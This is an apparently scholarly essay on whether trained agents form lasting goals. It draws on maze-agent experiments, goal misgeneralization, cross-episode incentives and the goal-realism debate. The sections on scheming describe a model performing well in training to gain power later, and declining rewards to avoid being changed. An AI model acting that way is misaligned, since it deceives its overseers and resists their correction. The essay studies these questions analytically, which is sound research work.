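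But an agent can rank objects consistently without having an end. If it is drawn to each object with a fixed strength and goes to whichever draws it more, its ranking will be consistent whatever the source of the attraction. Research on animals has run into the same difficulty. Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025), in *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training*, trained bees on four overlapping pairs of odours, AB, BC, CD and DE, in which only the first-named odour was followed by sugar. A bee that had worked out the order should respond more to B than to D, but the bees responded to both about equally. They responded most often to A, which had always come with sugar, and least often to E, which never had.

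Their reward history alone had ranked A above B and D, and B and D above E. Giurfa and colleagues add that models using only strengths learned from reward have reproduced even the preference for B over D in several other species, although they fail in some experiments. The maze agents' figure of 89.73% is evidence against choices that vary haphazardly from pair to pair, but it doesn't show whether the scores measure ends or the strengths of learned responses.

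### What the first stage leaves behind

One agent learned to fetch a blue diamond and then a red cross. Afterwards it valued crosses, as expected, but it also kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. An agent trained only on the red cross did not have these preferences to anything like the same degree. (The score for a feature such as blue is an average over the objects that have it.)

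Brown and Young checked this across all the two-stage agents without distractors. To measure the effect of starting with a blue object, for instance, they compared agents whose first object was blue with agents whose training differed only in that colour. Features of the first object scored much higher than they did when the first object lacked them, whether or not the two objects shared a feature.

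In a second case, the two training objects shared a feature. An agent trained first on another red object and then on a red cross ended up valuing crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross, while its preference for red grew stronger. Across the two-stage agents, the preference for a shared feature strengthened in the second stage, and the preference for the new feature grew less than usual.

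Brown and Young note that their findings are consistent with research on how networks can lose some of their ability to learn as training goes on. But a general loss can't fully explain why the agents learned the new feature less well. The comparison agents had also been through a first stage, with an object that shared nothing with the second, and they learned the new feature better.

The training records suggest another reason. When the rewarded object changed, an agent's performance often dropped and then recovered quickly. Sometimes it didn't drop at all, because the new object had a feature that already attracted the agent. For example, an agent that goes to red things will fetch a red cross from the start, so it has little to gain from learning about crosses.

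This also makes training order matter when the objects share a feature. Agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second. When the objects had nothing in common, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

Some features attracted agents more strongly than others from the start. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. Black had the least effect, probably because the walls were black too.

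### Predicting an agent from ten numbers

Each agent's network has 4.8 million weights. Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces them with a list of ten hidden numbers, **w**, and simulates how training would change those numbers. There are also ten colours and shapes in total. A table called the saliency matrix, S, converts **w** into a value for each feature. It also sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature spills over to others.

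An object's value, v, is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape:

v = φ · S**w**

Here φ is a list of ten entries, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. If the object is alone in the maze, the model predicts that the agent will go to it with probability e^v / (1 + e^v).

Simulated training raises this probability, but it also includes a bonus for keeping some randomness in the choice. The weight on the bonus is τ. As v rises, further gains in probability become smaller compared with the lost randomness, and the two balance when v reaches 1/τ. If training continues to that point, the new numbers are

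**w**_new = **w**_old + [(1/τ − φ · S**w**_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The numerator is the object's shortfall, its target value minus its present value. The rest of the formula divides the shortfall among the object's features. Geometrically, this is a projection, so the new **w** is the setting nearest to the old one that gives the object its target value. In the model, retraining therefore changes the agent no more than the new object requires.

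In a simplified case, S is the identity matrix, so each hidden number is the value of exactly one feature. All the values start at zero, and the target is 2.

1. The agent trains on a red cross, whose value is 0. The shortfall is 2, divided equally between two features, so red becomes 1 and cross becomes 1.
2. The agent then trains on a red diamond. Red already contributes 1 and diamond contributes 0, so the shortfall is only 1. Red rises to 1.5 and diamond to 0.5. Cross stays at 1, because no cross was present.
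3. The red diamond now has a value of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, as training required. The red cross has a value of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5.

The old object, the red cross, scores higher than the new one, the red diamond, and higher than it did before the second stage. With both in the maze, the model gives a probability of 59% for the cross, 36% for the diamond and 5% for neither. Reversing the training order gives the diamond the advantage. If the second object had been a blue diamond, all four features would have ended at 1 and the order would not have mattered.

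This is an idealisation, since real agents learn some features faster than others. When Brown and Young fitted the model to all 298 agents, τ came out at 0.698, which puts the target at 1.43. The hidden numbers start at −0.372, which makes the untrained agent slightly unlikely to pursue anything. Putting their fitted parameters into the same formula gives these values:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Red cross | Red diamond |
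|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 | 1.43 | −0.94 |
| Red diamond only | 0.67 | −0.71 | 0.76 | −0.04 | 1.43 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 2.43 | 1.43 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 1.43 | 1.86 |

The agent still values the first object more in both orders, although by a wider margin when that object is the cross. The figures also agree with much of what Brown and Young measured. The value of a cross is 1.63 if the agent trains on it alone, but only 0.28 if it trains on a red diamond first. Similarly, their agent learned little about crosses after training on another red object.

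The fit is worse for the agent trained only on the red diamond. The formula gives red and diamond similar values, whereas the real agent strongly preferred red. In the formula, training on diamonds also raises the value of circles, by about a third as much as it raises the value of diamonds, so an agent may be drawn to a circle without ever having seen one. Each object is only 16 by 16 pixels, so the two shapes may look alike to the network.

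### The same arithmetic as conditioning

Brown and Young point out that their model strongly resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of how animals learn to associate cues with rewards. *How common is a common error term?* gives its formula as

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

ΔV is the change in a cue's strength on one trial, and α and β are learning rates for the cue and the reward. λ is the strength the reward can support, and ΣV is the total strength of all cues present. An animal learns from the difference between λ and ΣV, so it learns little from a reward the cues already predict. In the maze example, λ corresponds to the target of 2 and ΣV to the object's present value.

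The best-known consequence is *blocking*, which *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* describes step by step. An animal first learns that cue A predicts a reward. Then A and a new cue, B, appear together before the same reward. B gains little strength, even though the reward follows it every time, because A already predicts almost all of the reward. The diamond in the worked example is partly blocked, ending at 0.5 instead of 1, because red already supplies half of the target. The red cross agent's weak interest in red resembles *overshadowing*, in which a conspicuous cue gains strength at the expense of a less conspicuous one. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* explains how the Rescorla–Wagner model can produce overshadowing by giving cues different salience.

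The resemblance suggests a test beyond Brown and Young's one- and two-stage agents. Rescorla found that if two cues have each been rewarded separately, rewarding them together makes animals respond less to them. The two strengths add up to more than the reward supports, so both fall. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* calls this effect overexpectation. In the maze example, the red cross has a value of 2.5 after the second stage, which is above the target of 2, so a third stage on the red cross should lower red to 1.25 and cross to 0.75. If the agent's end were simply to reach red crosses, we would not expect more reward for reaching them to make them less attractive.

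### How much the order matters

Brown and Young compared their model with simpler versions, including one that ignores the order of the training stages and one that uses only the last stage. The error below is a standard measure of the difference between predicted and observed choices, so lower is better. The last column gives the error on a harder test, in which they fitted each model to one-stage agents and used it to predict the choices of two-stage agents.

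| Model | Error, all agents | Right favourite | Error, two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 87.7% | 0.185 |
| Order ignored | 0.153 | 87.1% | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 77.3% | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | – | 0.378 |

The model that uses only the last stage does much worse than the full model, which is good evidence that the first stage has a lasting effect. The agents can't be described by their latest training alone. (These percentages count how often the agent reached each object in all its episodes. When Brown and Young left out the episodes in which it reached neither, the full model's figure fell to 79.0%.)

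Ignoring the order of training makes the predictions only slightly worse, though. When Brown and Young fitted the models to some training sequences and tested them on others, the difference between the model that uses order and the one that ignores it was smaller than the uncertainty in either result. This is partly because order can't matter for an agent with one training stage, and it hardly matters when two objects share no feature. The model that ignores order falls further behind in the harder test, so the effect of order seems real but small.

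For most agents, knowing which objects earned reward at some point in training is enough to predict what they will pursue. The agents mostly seem to accumulate attractions rather than hold on to an early end against later training. Early training has a special advantage only when it makes later learning unnecessary.

### When the old object stops paying

In these mazes, an agent can easily learn to pursue a second object while keeping its attraction to the first, because the second stage of training does not penalize that attraction. When the red diamond is the only object in the maze, an agent that is still drawn to crosses loses no reward.

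In the simplified example, if the red cross stays in the maze as an unrewarded distractor during the second stage, the agent begins that stage with a 67% chance of going to the cross and a 24% chance of going to the red diamond. The first step of training lowers the value of the cross shape by almost nine-tenths as much as it raises the value of the diamond shape, and barely changes the value of red. Training continues until the agent chooses the diamond 88% of the time. If the cross had been absent during the second stage, the agent would have chosen the diamond only 36% of the time in a maze containing both.

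*Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a later study of a different kind of agent, found that old behaviour can disappear very quickly once it conflicts with the reward. Its learners first pick up a rule of conduct from humans, then enter a sandbox that rewards only completing the task. In networks that trained only on the new experience, the probability of breaking the rule rose from below 0.7% to 99.9% after 500 rounds at the highest learning rate. At every learning rate tested, it passed 99% within five encounters with each situation. Networks that also kept training on their earlier experience, a method called replay, continued to follow the rule almost every time.

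The maze agents had no such replay, so their preferences probably lasted because later training did nothing to change them. If so, their persistence is little evidence of how much the agents would give up to satisfy them.

The training method may also help preserve old behaviour. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a new task to language models and a robot-control model. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers supplied from outside, while reinforcement learning rewards good answers among those the model produces itself. Both methods taught the new task, but supervised fine-tuning did far more damage to earlier abilities. The damage depended on how far the model's behaviour on the new task moved from its starting point. Reinforcement learning moved it less because it strengthens answers the model already gives with some probability.

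This resembles the projection in Brown and Young's model, which also finds the nearest setting that meets the new demand. In a small image-classification task, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct answers were closest to the original model's behaviour. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage doesn't come from reward itself. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise traces the advantage to training on a model's own recent output, and finds that supervised training can gain much of it by generating fresh examples at every pass through the data. Both studies measure abilities, so they support the general mechanism but don't show that preferences survive in the same way.

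### Attraction to features

The best evidence for ends in Brown and Young's study is that an agent's choices among unfamiliar objects follow a ranking, and part of that ranking survives a change in what earns reward. The agent also recovers quickly after the switch, which suggests that it keeps its skill at getting through mazes and applies it to a new target. An agent that had learned separate moves for red crosses and red diamonds would have to learn from scratch.

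It is less clear that the end that survives retraining could be "reach the red cross". In the worked example, the red cross became more attractive when the agent earned reward for reaching something else. That makes little sense if the agent values red crosses as such, but it follows if the agent is drawn separately to red things and to crosses, and these attractions add up.

Adding up feature values doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour, however. Brown and Young found that the lowest possible error for any description of this kind was 0.125, even with separate feature values for each agent. Giving each agent a separate score for every object lowered the minimum to 0.092. Some agents therefore seem to respond to particular combinations of colour and shape, or at least to something that adding the two cannot capture.

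An attraction to crosses could be an end or a habit. The model assigns a value to each object and assumes the agent can reach it, so it can't distinguish an agent that looks for crosses from one that has learned to approach them. Its similarity to a theory of conditioning doesn't show that the attraction is a habit either. As *How common is a common error term?* notes, the associations an animal forms can include the sensory and motivational properties of the reward, and goal-directed behaviour also needs this kind of knowledge.

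An agent that goes to its old object after retraining has not failed a devaluation test. Unlike the rats in those tests, the agents trained without distractors had not encountered the old object since it stopped earning reward, so they could not have learned that it was now worthless.

All the agents used the same kind of network and the same training algorithm, in one kind of maze. Brown and Young think the preference for shape over colour reflects the design of convolutional networks. They acknowledge that much longer training might weaken the influence of conspicuous features and early values. They also think it is important to test algorithms that learn the value of each action next.

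They trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that the many combinations of colours and shapes partly make up for this. That is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents, but it doesn't help with the case studies, each of which compares two or three individual networks. Given the variation between seeds that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, another agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross might keep less of its attraction to blue.

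## From repeated behaviour to a lasting end: where the inference holds and fails

When an agent still goes to crosses after the reward has moved to something else, or runs to the right in level after level, it is natural to conclude that it carries an end with it. Written out, the inference has four steps:

1. The agent seeks the same target in environments unlike those it trained in.
2. It gets there by different sequences of actions, depending on the layout.
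3. No simpler rule linking cues to responses explains this behaviour as well.
4. So the agent has an end, and it carries that end from one environment to the next.

The experiments support step 2 best. The mouse takes a different route to the corner in each maze, and the CoinRun agent makes different jumps in each level. Step 1 is less secure because someone has to decide what counts as the same target, which was hard for the yellow gem.

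Step 3 is the weakest because it is a claim about every rule that training might have produced, and nobody can list them all. Researchers who looked for simpler rules have also kept finding them, such as "move right" in CoinRun or one based on a line-shaped patch in one colour channel. In the cheese maze, a rule for comparing the branches at a fork could still explain much of what the mouse does.

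"Simpler" is also ambiguous. It can mean shorter to state, and step 3 is often true in this sense, because naming a destination usually takes fewer words than listing moves. But we can learn little about what produced a path from a short description of it, so step 4 doesn't follow.

"Simpler" can also mean easier for training to produce. In that sense, step 3 would support step 4, because ruling out the more likely mechanisms would leave an end as the best explanation. But researchers don't know enough about what training tends to produce to rule those mechanisms out. The formal definition of goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues compares how well two kinds of description fit a path, so it can establish step 3 only in the first sense of "simpler".

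### From one episode to the next

Even if all four steps held for some agent, its end might not extend beyond a single episode. The mouse has no memory, so if it goes to the corner in a thousand mazes, its unchanged weights are enough to explain the repetition. The repetition doesn't show that the mouse has a plan spanning those mazes.

An agent can act in one episode for the sake of another only if something connects the two. The agent might remember the earlier episode, the environment might keep a change the agent made, or the agent's behaviour might alter its later weights. In the tests, the environment reset after each episode and the weights never changed, so the agent that hoarded surplus keys could not take one into the next maze. DeepMind's CoinRun agents had a memory, but remembering an earlier level would not have helped them plan across levels, because nothing they did in one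 level could affect the next.

During training, the agents' behaviour affected their later weights, because the algorithm used their results to change the network. But a picture of a maze contains no information about the training process, so the agents had no way to take this into account.

None of these game-playing agents ever had to choose between reward now and more reward in a later episode. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a test around that choice. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, and the training algorithm counts only the present round's reward. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, discusses the version in which keeping 1 point costs the next day's agent 10. The possible rewards for one day are:

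| | Keeps the point today | Gives it away today |
|---|---|---|
| Gave it away yesterday | 11 | 10 |
| Kept it yesterday | 1 | 0 |

Keeping the point earns 1 more than giving it away in both rows. An ordinary policy-gradient method strengthens whichever action earns more within the day and does not credit yesterday's choice for today's good start. The agent therefore learns to keep the point, although always giving it away would earn about ten times as much. Langosco and colleagues used a method from this family, so their agents might not have learned to make such sacrifices even in games that allowed them.

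Q-learning works differently because it keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action. An agent that gives its point away on most days usually starts the day with 10 points, so its estimate for giving is high. If it keeps the point once, it gets 11, but if it keeps the point again the next day, it gets only 1, and its estimate for keeping falls. With certain settings, some agents settled into giving the point away almost 90% of the time.

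Krueger and colleagues also found that an outer layer of selection can produce this behaviour. In population-based training, many learners train in parallel, and after each interval the algorithm replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that gives its points away collects more over the interval, so the algorithm tends to copy it, even though each learner is trained to optimize only for the present. Moving the learners between copies of the environment prevented this in the simple tests, because another learner then received the benefit, but it did not work well in a simulation of a news recommender.

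These agents give something up in one episode and gain in the next. But a Q-learning agent of this kind needs only a running estimate for each of its two actions, and never has to predict what will happen in the next episode. A sacrifice across episodes can therefore also be a habit. Like a detour around an obstacle, it would be good evidence of an end only if training had not already taught the agent to make it.

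### What the games leave open about scheming

Carlsmith defines "scheming" as performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A scheming model must understand that it is in training, have a goal that extends beyond the episode, and judge that good behaviour now will serve that goal. In 2023 he estimated that standard training on long, varied tasks would have about a 25% chance of producing scheming in a goal-directed model that was somewhat above human level and understood its situation.

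The game experiments support one part of this account, because they show that training can produce behaviour aimed at something other than what the designers rewarded. But they provide no evidence about how far ahead that behaviour is aimed. In CoinRun, an agent trying to reach the right-hand end of the current level would make the same moves on every screen as one trying to reach the right-hand end of as many levels as possible. Moving the coin tests whether the agent is heading for the coin or the end of the level, but not whether its aim extends beyond that level.

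Whether models will develop longer horizons by themselves is therefore a matter of argument. Carlsmith points out that many goals have no natural time limit. A model that learns to solve the maths problems people give it, with five minutes for each, might still care whether a problem gets solved after that. But training penalises such a goal whenever the model gives up reward to pursue it. A model that spent its five minutes writing an appeal for mathematicians to solve the problem over the next century would get no reward.

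He suggests that developers could look for such goals by offering a model a choice between gold coins now and more gold coins after the episode, and training it not to wait. This should work best before the model understands that it is in training, because a schemer that understands this might turn down the later coins to avoid being changed.

Experimenters could give maze agents a similar choice. Suppose opening a door takes five extra steps now, but the door then stays open in later episodes and saves three steps in each of the next ten mazes. An agent with an end limited to the present maze should leave the door shut. If an agent opened it, the experimenters would have to check that training had not simply rewarded opening doors.

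Carlsmith also describes how a model might develop a long-term goal from something close to habit. It might first acquire many vague tendencies to collect coins, then reflect on them and conclude that it really wants as many coins as possible over all time. He doubts that people's occasional conversion to very long-term goals is much of a guide to what AI systems will do. But if a model can form a goal this way, finding only habits in a small network would not rule out a more capable system with similar habits forming a lasting end. The maze agents can't reflect on their tendencies, so experiments on them can't test whether this happens.

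### The case for goal reductionism

Besides the argument about the frog, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gives several reasons to think that behaviour is more fundamental than goals. One is that keeping the goal in a separate "slot" would be inefficient. The network would have to learn and keep information that is useless for its present goal, in case another goal needed it, and avoid shortcuts that work for only one goal. Training a whole network for a single task usually gives better results than assembling it from separately trained, reusable parts, so Belrose and Pope don't expect training to produce a clean slot.

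The cheese-maze network partly fits this expectation. Researchers could redirect the mouse by editing the network's activations, but the edits worked poorly in places where cheese had not appeared during training.

Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner objective might not govern what a system does, even if the system has one. They imagine a hospital planning system that works as follows:

1. A language model proposes N plans for an operation.
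2. A classifier, trained on past cases, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit.
3. The system picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

With a small N, the plans mostly reflect what the language model tends to propose. With a very large N, the system finds plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate. Belrose and Pope think the system would be unlikely to find plans to blackmail the hospital, because such plans would not best match the features the classifier learned from ordinary cases. More search would therefore not make the system determined to avoid lawsuits.

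This example shows that we can easily misname an inner objective, but it is weaker evidence that inner objectives are irrelevant. The classifier's score still explains why the staff are cleaning the room, and a different classifier would lead to different plans. A goal realist could say that the system's real end is a low score, and that "avoid lawsuits" was only the designers' name for it.

Their more constructive argument is that reductionism makes goals easier to predict. On their account, training shapes nearly all AI systems to imitate patterns of behaviour. They count reinforcement learning as imitation too, by treating runs that did worse than expected as examples of what not to do. If the training data contain behaviour we would describe as pursuing a goal, we should expect the trained system's behaviour to fit a similar description.

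Some of the game results support this. The CoinRun agents in *Goal Misgeneralization* followed coins after training on levels where the coin's position varied, and Brown and Young could predict most of their agents' preferences from the objects that had earned reward. But nobody could have used the training data alone to predict the differences between maze agents that varied only in their random seeds.

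Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which patterns will become stronger in unfamiliar situations. This is the main question for goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun training data contained running right and reaching coins equally often, so a prediction also requires some account of which one the network will learn.

### Replies, and the comparison with behaviourism

In a comment on the essay, Carlsmith replies that goals seem to explain much of what people do. For example, he might buy a ticket to New York because he wants to go there, with both that goal and how the ticket serves it in mind. He suspects reductionism can't capture this. He adds that if models are goal-directed only in some much weaker sense, scheming becomes far less likely.

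John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects to the essay's argument on the grounds that training a network as a whole doesn't guarantee that its goals and skills will be mixed together. Evolution shaped whole organisms, not separate parts, yet they turned out very modular. One of the essay's authors answered that "modularity" is too vague a concept to be useful here.

Wentworth also points out that goals can be reduced to something more basic without being reduced to behaviour. A goal could consist of some mechanism inside the system, just as heat consists of the motion of molecules without being any less real. Belrose and Pope argue in a footnote replying to this that an agent's goal can't change without its behaviour changing in some possible situation, since a difference in goals that never affected behaviour would have no practical consequences.

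This seems right, but it makes prediction from training data harder. If an agent's goal depends on what it would do in every possible situation, much of the relevant behaviour never occurred in training.

Wentworth compares the essay's position with behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain what animals and people do without referring to inner states. He says psychologists had good reasons for abandoning it and expects those reasons to apply to language models. He thinks the essay's main point about goals is probably mostly true of present language models and false of humans.

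The author who replied thinks psychologists abandoned behaviourism for rather bad reasons, and cites psychology's trouble replicating its findings. They also find behaviourism much more plausible for AI than for people, because the equations of common training methods directly raise the probability of some actions and lower that of others.

Those equations describe the training pressure on a network but don't determine what it learns. In the plus-maze, for example, a record of which responses had been rewarded with food would not have shown which rats would repeat their old turn from a new start and which would go to the place where they had found food. A behaviourist can describe the rats' behaviour in a way that covers the new start, but only after seeing the result.

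Other commenters thought the dispute mattered less than it seemed. One noted that some possible change to a person's brain would make them consistently pursue something else, whether or not the brain has anything like a goal slot. Another expected people to deliberately build AI systems with goals in the ordinary sense, and thought some of those goals would differ from what the designers intended. Neither point depends on a strong form of goal realism.

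### Goals made of heuristics

Carlsmith's *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* makes the dispute look less like a choice between goals and heuristics. He thinks goal pursuit in people emerges partly from a tangle of heuristics. If it can emerge that way, then finding heuristics in a network doesn't show that the network has no goals.

In his everyday examples, someone walking past a jar of cookies may take one without having wanted it a moment earlier, and a bond trader may rely on rules of thumb that would fail in another market. Yet the same people can work out how to do a task they have never done before, and often do it reasonably well the first time. They have both habits tied to particular situations and a general ability to find means to an end.

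Carlsmith expects this mixture to be common in AI systems too. Varied tasks favour general reasoning about how to reach an end, while the need to act quickly in a narrow range of situations favours rules of thumb. He stresses that this messiness does not protect against dangerous behaviour, since people are messy in the same way and some still seek power.

But messiness does affect what we should expect when an agent's goal changes. Carlsmith imagines two people applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. They are equally clever and strong, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion distracts him and makes him hesitate. If an agent's goals and skills are mixed in this way, training can't give it a new goal without also changing its skills.

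Scheming may therefore need a cleaner kind of goal-directedness than most training tasks do. A helpful assistant could earn much of its reward through good local habits. A schemer would have to be helpful because it judged that this still served its goal, and be ready to stop when it no longer did. Carlsmith mentions AlphaStar, a program for playing the strategy game StarCraft that adapts flexibly in some ways but is brittle in others. It would need to be much more goal-directed to play well as part of a long-term plan.

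On this view, step 4 of the inference can be partly true. The cheese-maze agent has some of what an end requires, but much less than a bond trader who can learn a new market.

### Whether goal-directedness can be measured

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any measurement could settle such questions. They examine a behavioural definition by MacDermott and colleagues, which says that a system is goal-directed towards something to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is trying to get that thing.

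Suppose a mouse is looking for cheese in a maze that has none. No route is better than any other, so searching for cheese can't be told apart from wandering, and the measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives zero whatever the mouse does. The measure also becomes very hard to calculate when two mice compete, because the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do.

Even when there is cheese, it is unclear how specifically to describe the mouse's goal. The mouse might want this piece or any piece, and it might want to eat the cheese now or only to have it. If someone replaced the cheese with cream cheese, we would have to decide whether the mouse was still pursuing the same goal.

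Looking inside the system is also difficult, because two systems can pursue cheese by completely different mechanisms, and a method that works on one may fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be finding cheese, although nothing inside it represents cheese as such.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested the inner approach by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained separate classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights.

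That conclusion is too strong for the experiment. The researchers acknowledge that their classifiers may have been unsuitable. Units in a network can often swap places without changing what it does, which makes raw weights hard to compare between networks. Sorting data points into two classes is also a very weak example of having a goal. The maze researchers instead looked at activations in one running network and found values that tracked the cheese's location and affected the mouse's moves.

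The behavioural objections are more serious, but they mostly show that the question "does it want cheese?" is too vague. An experimenter can offer cream cheese, delay the meal or move the cheese, and each test has a definite answer. An end can be real even if these answers don't identify one precise goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe agents in realistic simulations, with other agents present, than try to measure goals directly. That could reveal dangerous behaviour without anyone having to decide what an agent wants. It would be less useful for predicting what the agent will do in situations the simulation left out, and such predictions are the main reason for attributing ends to agents.

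### Testing behaviour and beliefs together

A behavioural test can also mislead when the agent is mistaken about its surroundings. An agent that walks into a dead end may not be pursuing the goal, or it may have the goal's location wrong. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to tell these cases apart by checking each move against both the real grid and the agent's own representation of it.

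The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B in 300 grids of different sizes, from open to maze-like, with ten runs in each. They also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes require different moves but keep the task equally hard. None of them made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance, which is good evidence that it was not relying on a bias towards a few directions.

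To find out how the model represented the grid's layout, the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. The probe identified about 70–75% of squares correctly. It was poor at finding walls, but its predicted goal position was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in the largest grids.

The researchers treated the map decoded by the probe as the model's belief and checked which moves were best on it. About 87% of the model's moves were best on the real grid, and 82.5% were best on the decoded map. Of the moves that were not best on the real grid, 57.9% were best on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from a mistaken map rather than from failing to pursue the goal.

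The result is some evidence for this, but weaker than the figure makes it look. There are only four possible moves, and in open grids two of them are often equally good, so a wrong move would sometimes match the decoded map by chance. In the most maze-like grids, where there are fewer good moves, the figure fell to 37.4%.

The researchers also looked for plans. A second probe used activations recorded just before the model began to reason, and it predicted the model's first five moves correctly in 7.3% of runs, compared with about 0.1% expected from random guessing. After reasoning, the next move was easier to predict, but sequences of five or more moves were harder. The model seems to encode some information about its route in advance, and mainly the next step when it has to act.

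Being able to read information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. When the researchers transferred activations between grids with the goal or the agent in different places, the model's choices changed only if they edited every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. This causal evidence is weaker than the evidence from the cheese maze, where changing a single activation could redirect the mouse.

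This combination of tests is a good template for future work on trained agents, but the study can't show that training gave the model a lasting end, because the prompt named the goal every time. If the model heads for the goal square in grid after grid, the simplest explanation is that it received the same instruction in each. To study an end that comes from training, researchers would have to use the same methods on an agent whose instructions don't mention the goal.

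### One experiment with four changes

Such an experiment could also combine a moved target, a blocked route, a devalued outcome and an unfamiliar means. The agent would need a memory and information about its latest reward so that it could detect the devaluation without any change to its weights.

In training, the agent earns points for eating cheese or bread, which are always in the northern half of a maze with several routes. In separate rooms without food, it earns points for pushing crates onto marked squares. It also learns from apples and pears that food can go bad and start to cost points, but this never happens with cheese or bread. The test then has four stages:

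1. In a side room, the agent eats some cheese and loses points. In half of the runs, the bread costs points instead and the cheese is still good.
2. The agent enters a new maze with cheese in the southern half, where there was never any food in training.
3. A new kind of barrier closes the shortest route, and a crate blocks the only other one.
4. The experimenters record whether the agent pushes the crate aside and goes to the cheese, and give no points until the run is over.

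The agent has pushed crates before, but never to reach food. The views predict different results:

| View | Cheese still good | Cheese gone bad |
|---|---|---|
| Goal realism, with cheese as a means to points | Pushes the crate and takes the cheese | Leaves both alone |
| Goal realism, with cheese as an end in itself | Pushes the crate and takes the cheese | Does the same |
| Goal reductionism | Often stays at the barrier or goes north, and pushes the crate mainly where the scene resembles a crate room | Avoids the cheese in some layouts but not others |
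| Messy goal-directedness | Usually gets the cheese, with some odd failures | Usually leaves it, but may also get worse at finding its way |

The prediction in the reductionist row is based on the assumptions that the agent has learned context-triggered heuristics and that its training is a good guide to its behaviour. That prediction would fail if the agent pushed the crate in nearly every layout when the cheese was good, and almost never when the cheese was bad. Belrose and Pope could still say that "it wants points" is only a summary of what the agent does. But they would need to explain why training on separate tasks had produced behaviour with such a simple summary.

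If Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts are right, the result will instead depend on what counts as cheese. The experimenters could check this by repeating the test with cheese of another colour or shape. If two agents behaved alike but responded to different edits, that would support Rajcic and Søgaard's point that the same goal can have different mechanisms.

The experimenters would also need to show that a failure wasn't just a lack of skill. They could put a marked square beyond the crate and see whether the agent can push the crate in the same maze. They could use a probe to check that the agent has registered the cheese's new position, then edit that position while the agent is walking. An agent with a single adjustable target should turn towards the new position and push aside any crate in its way, even if the old position is closer.
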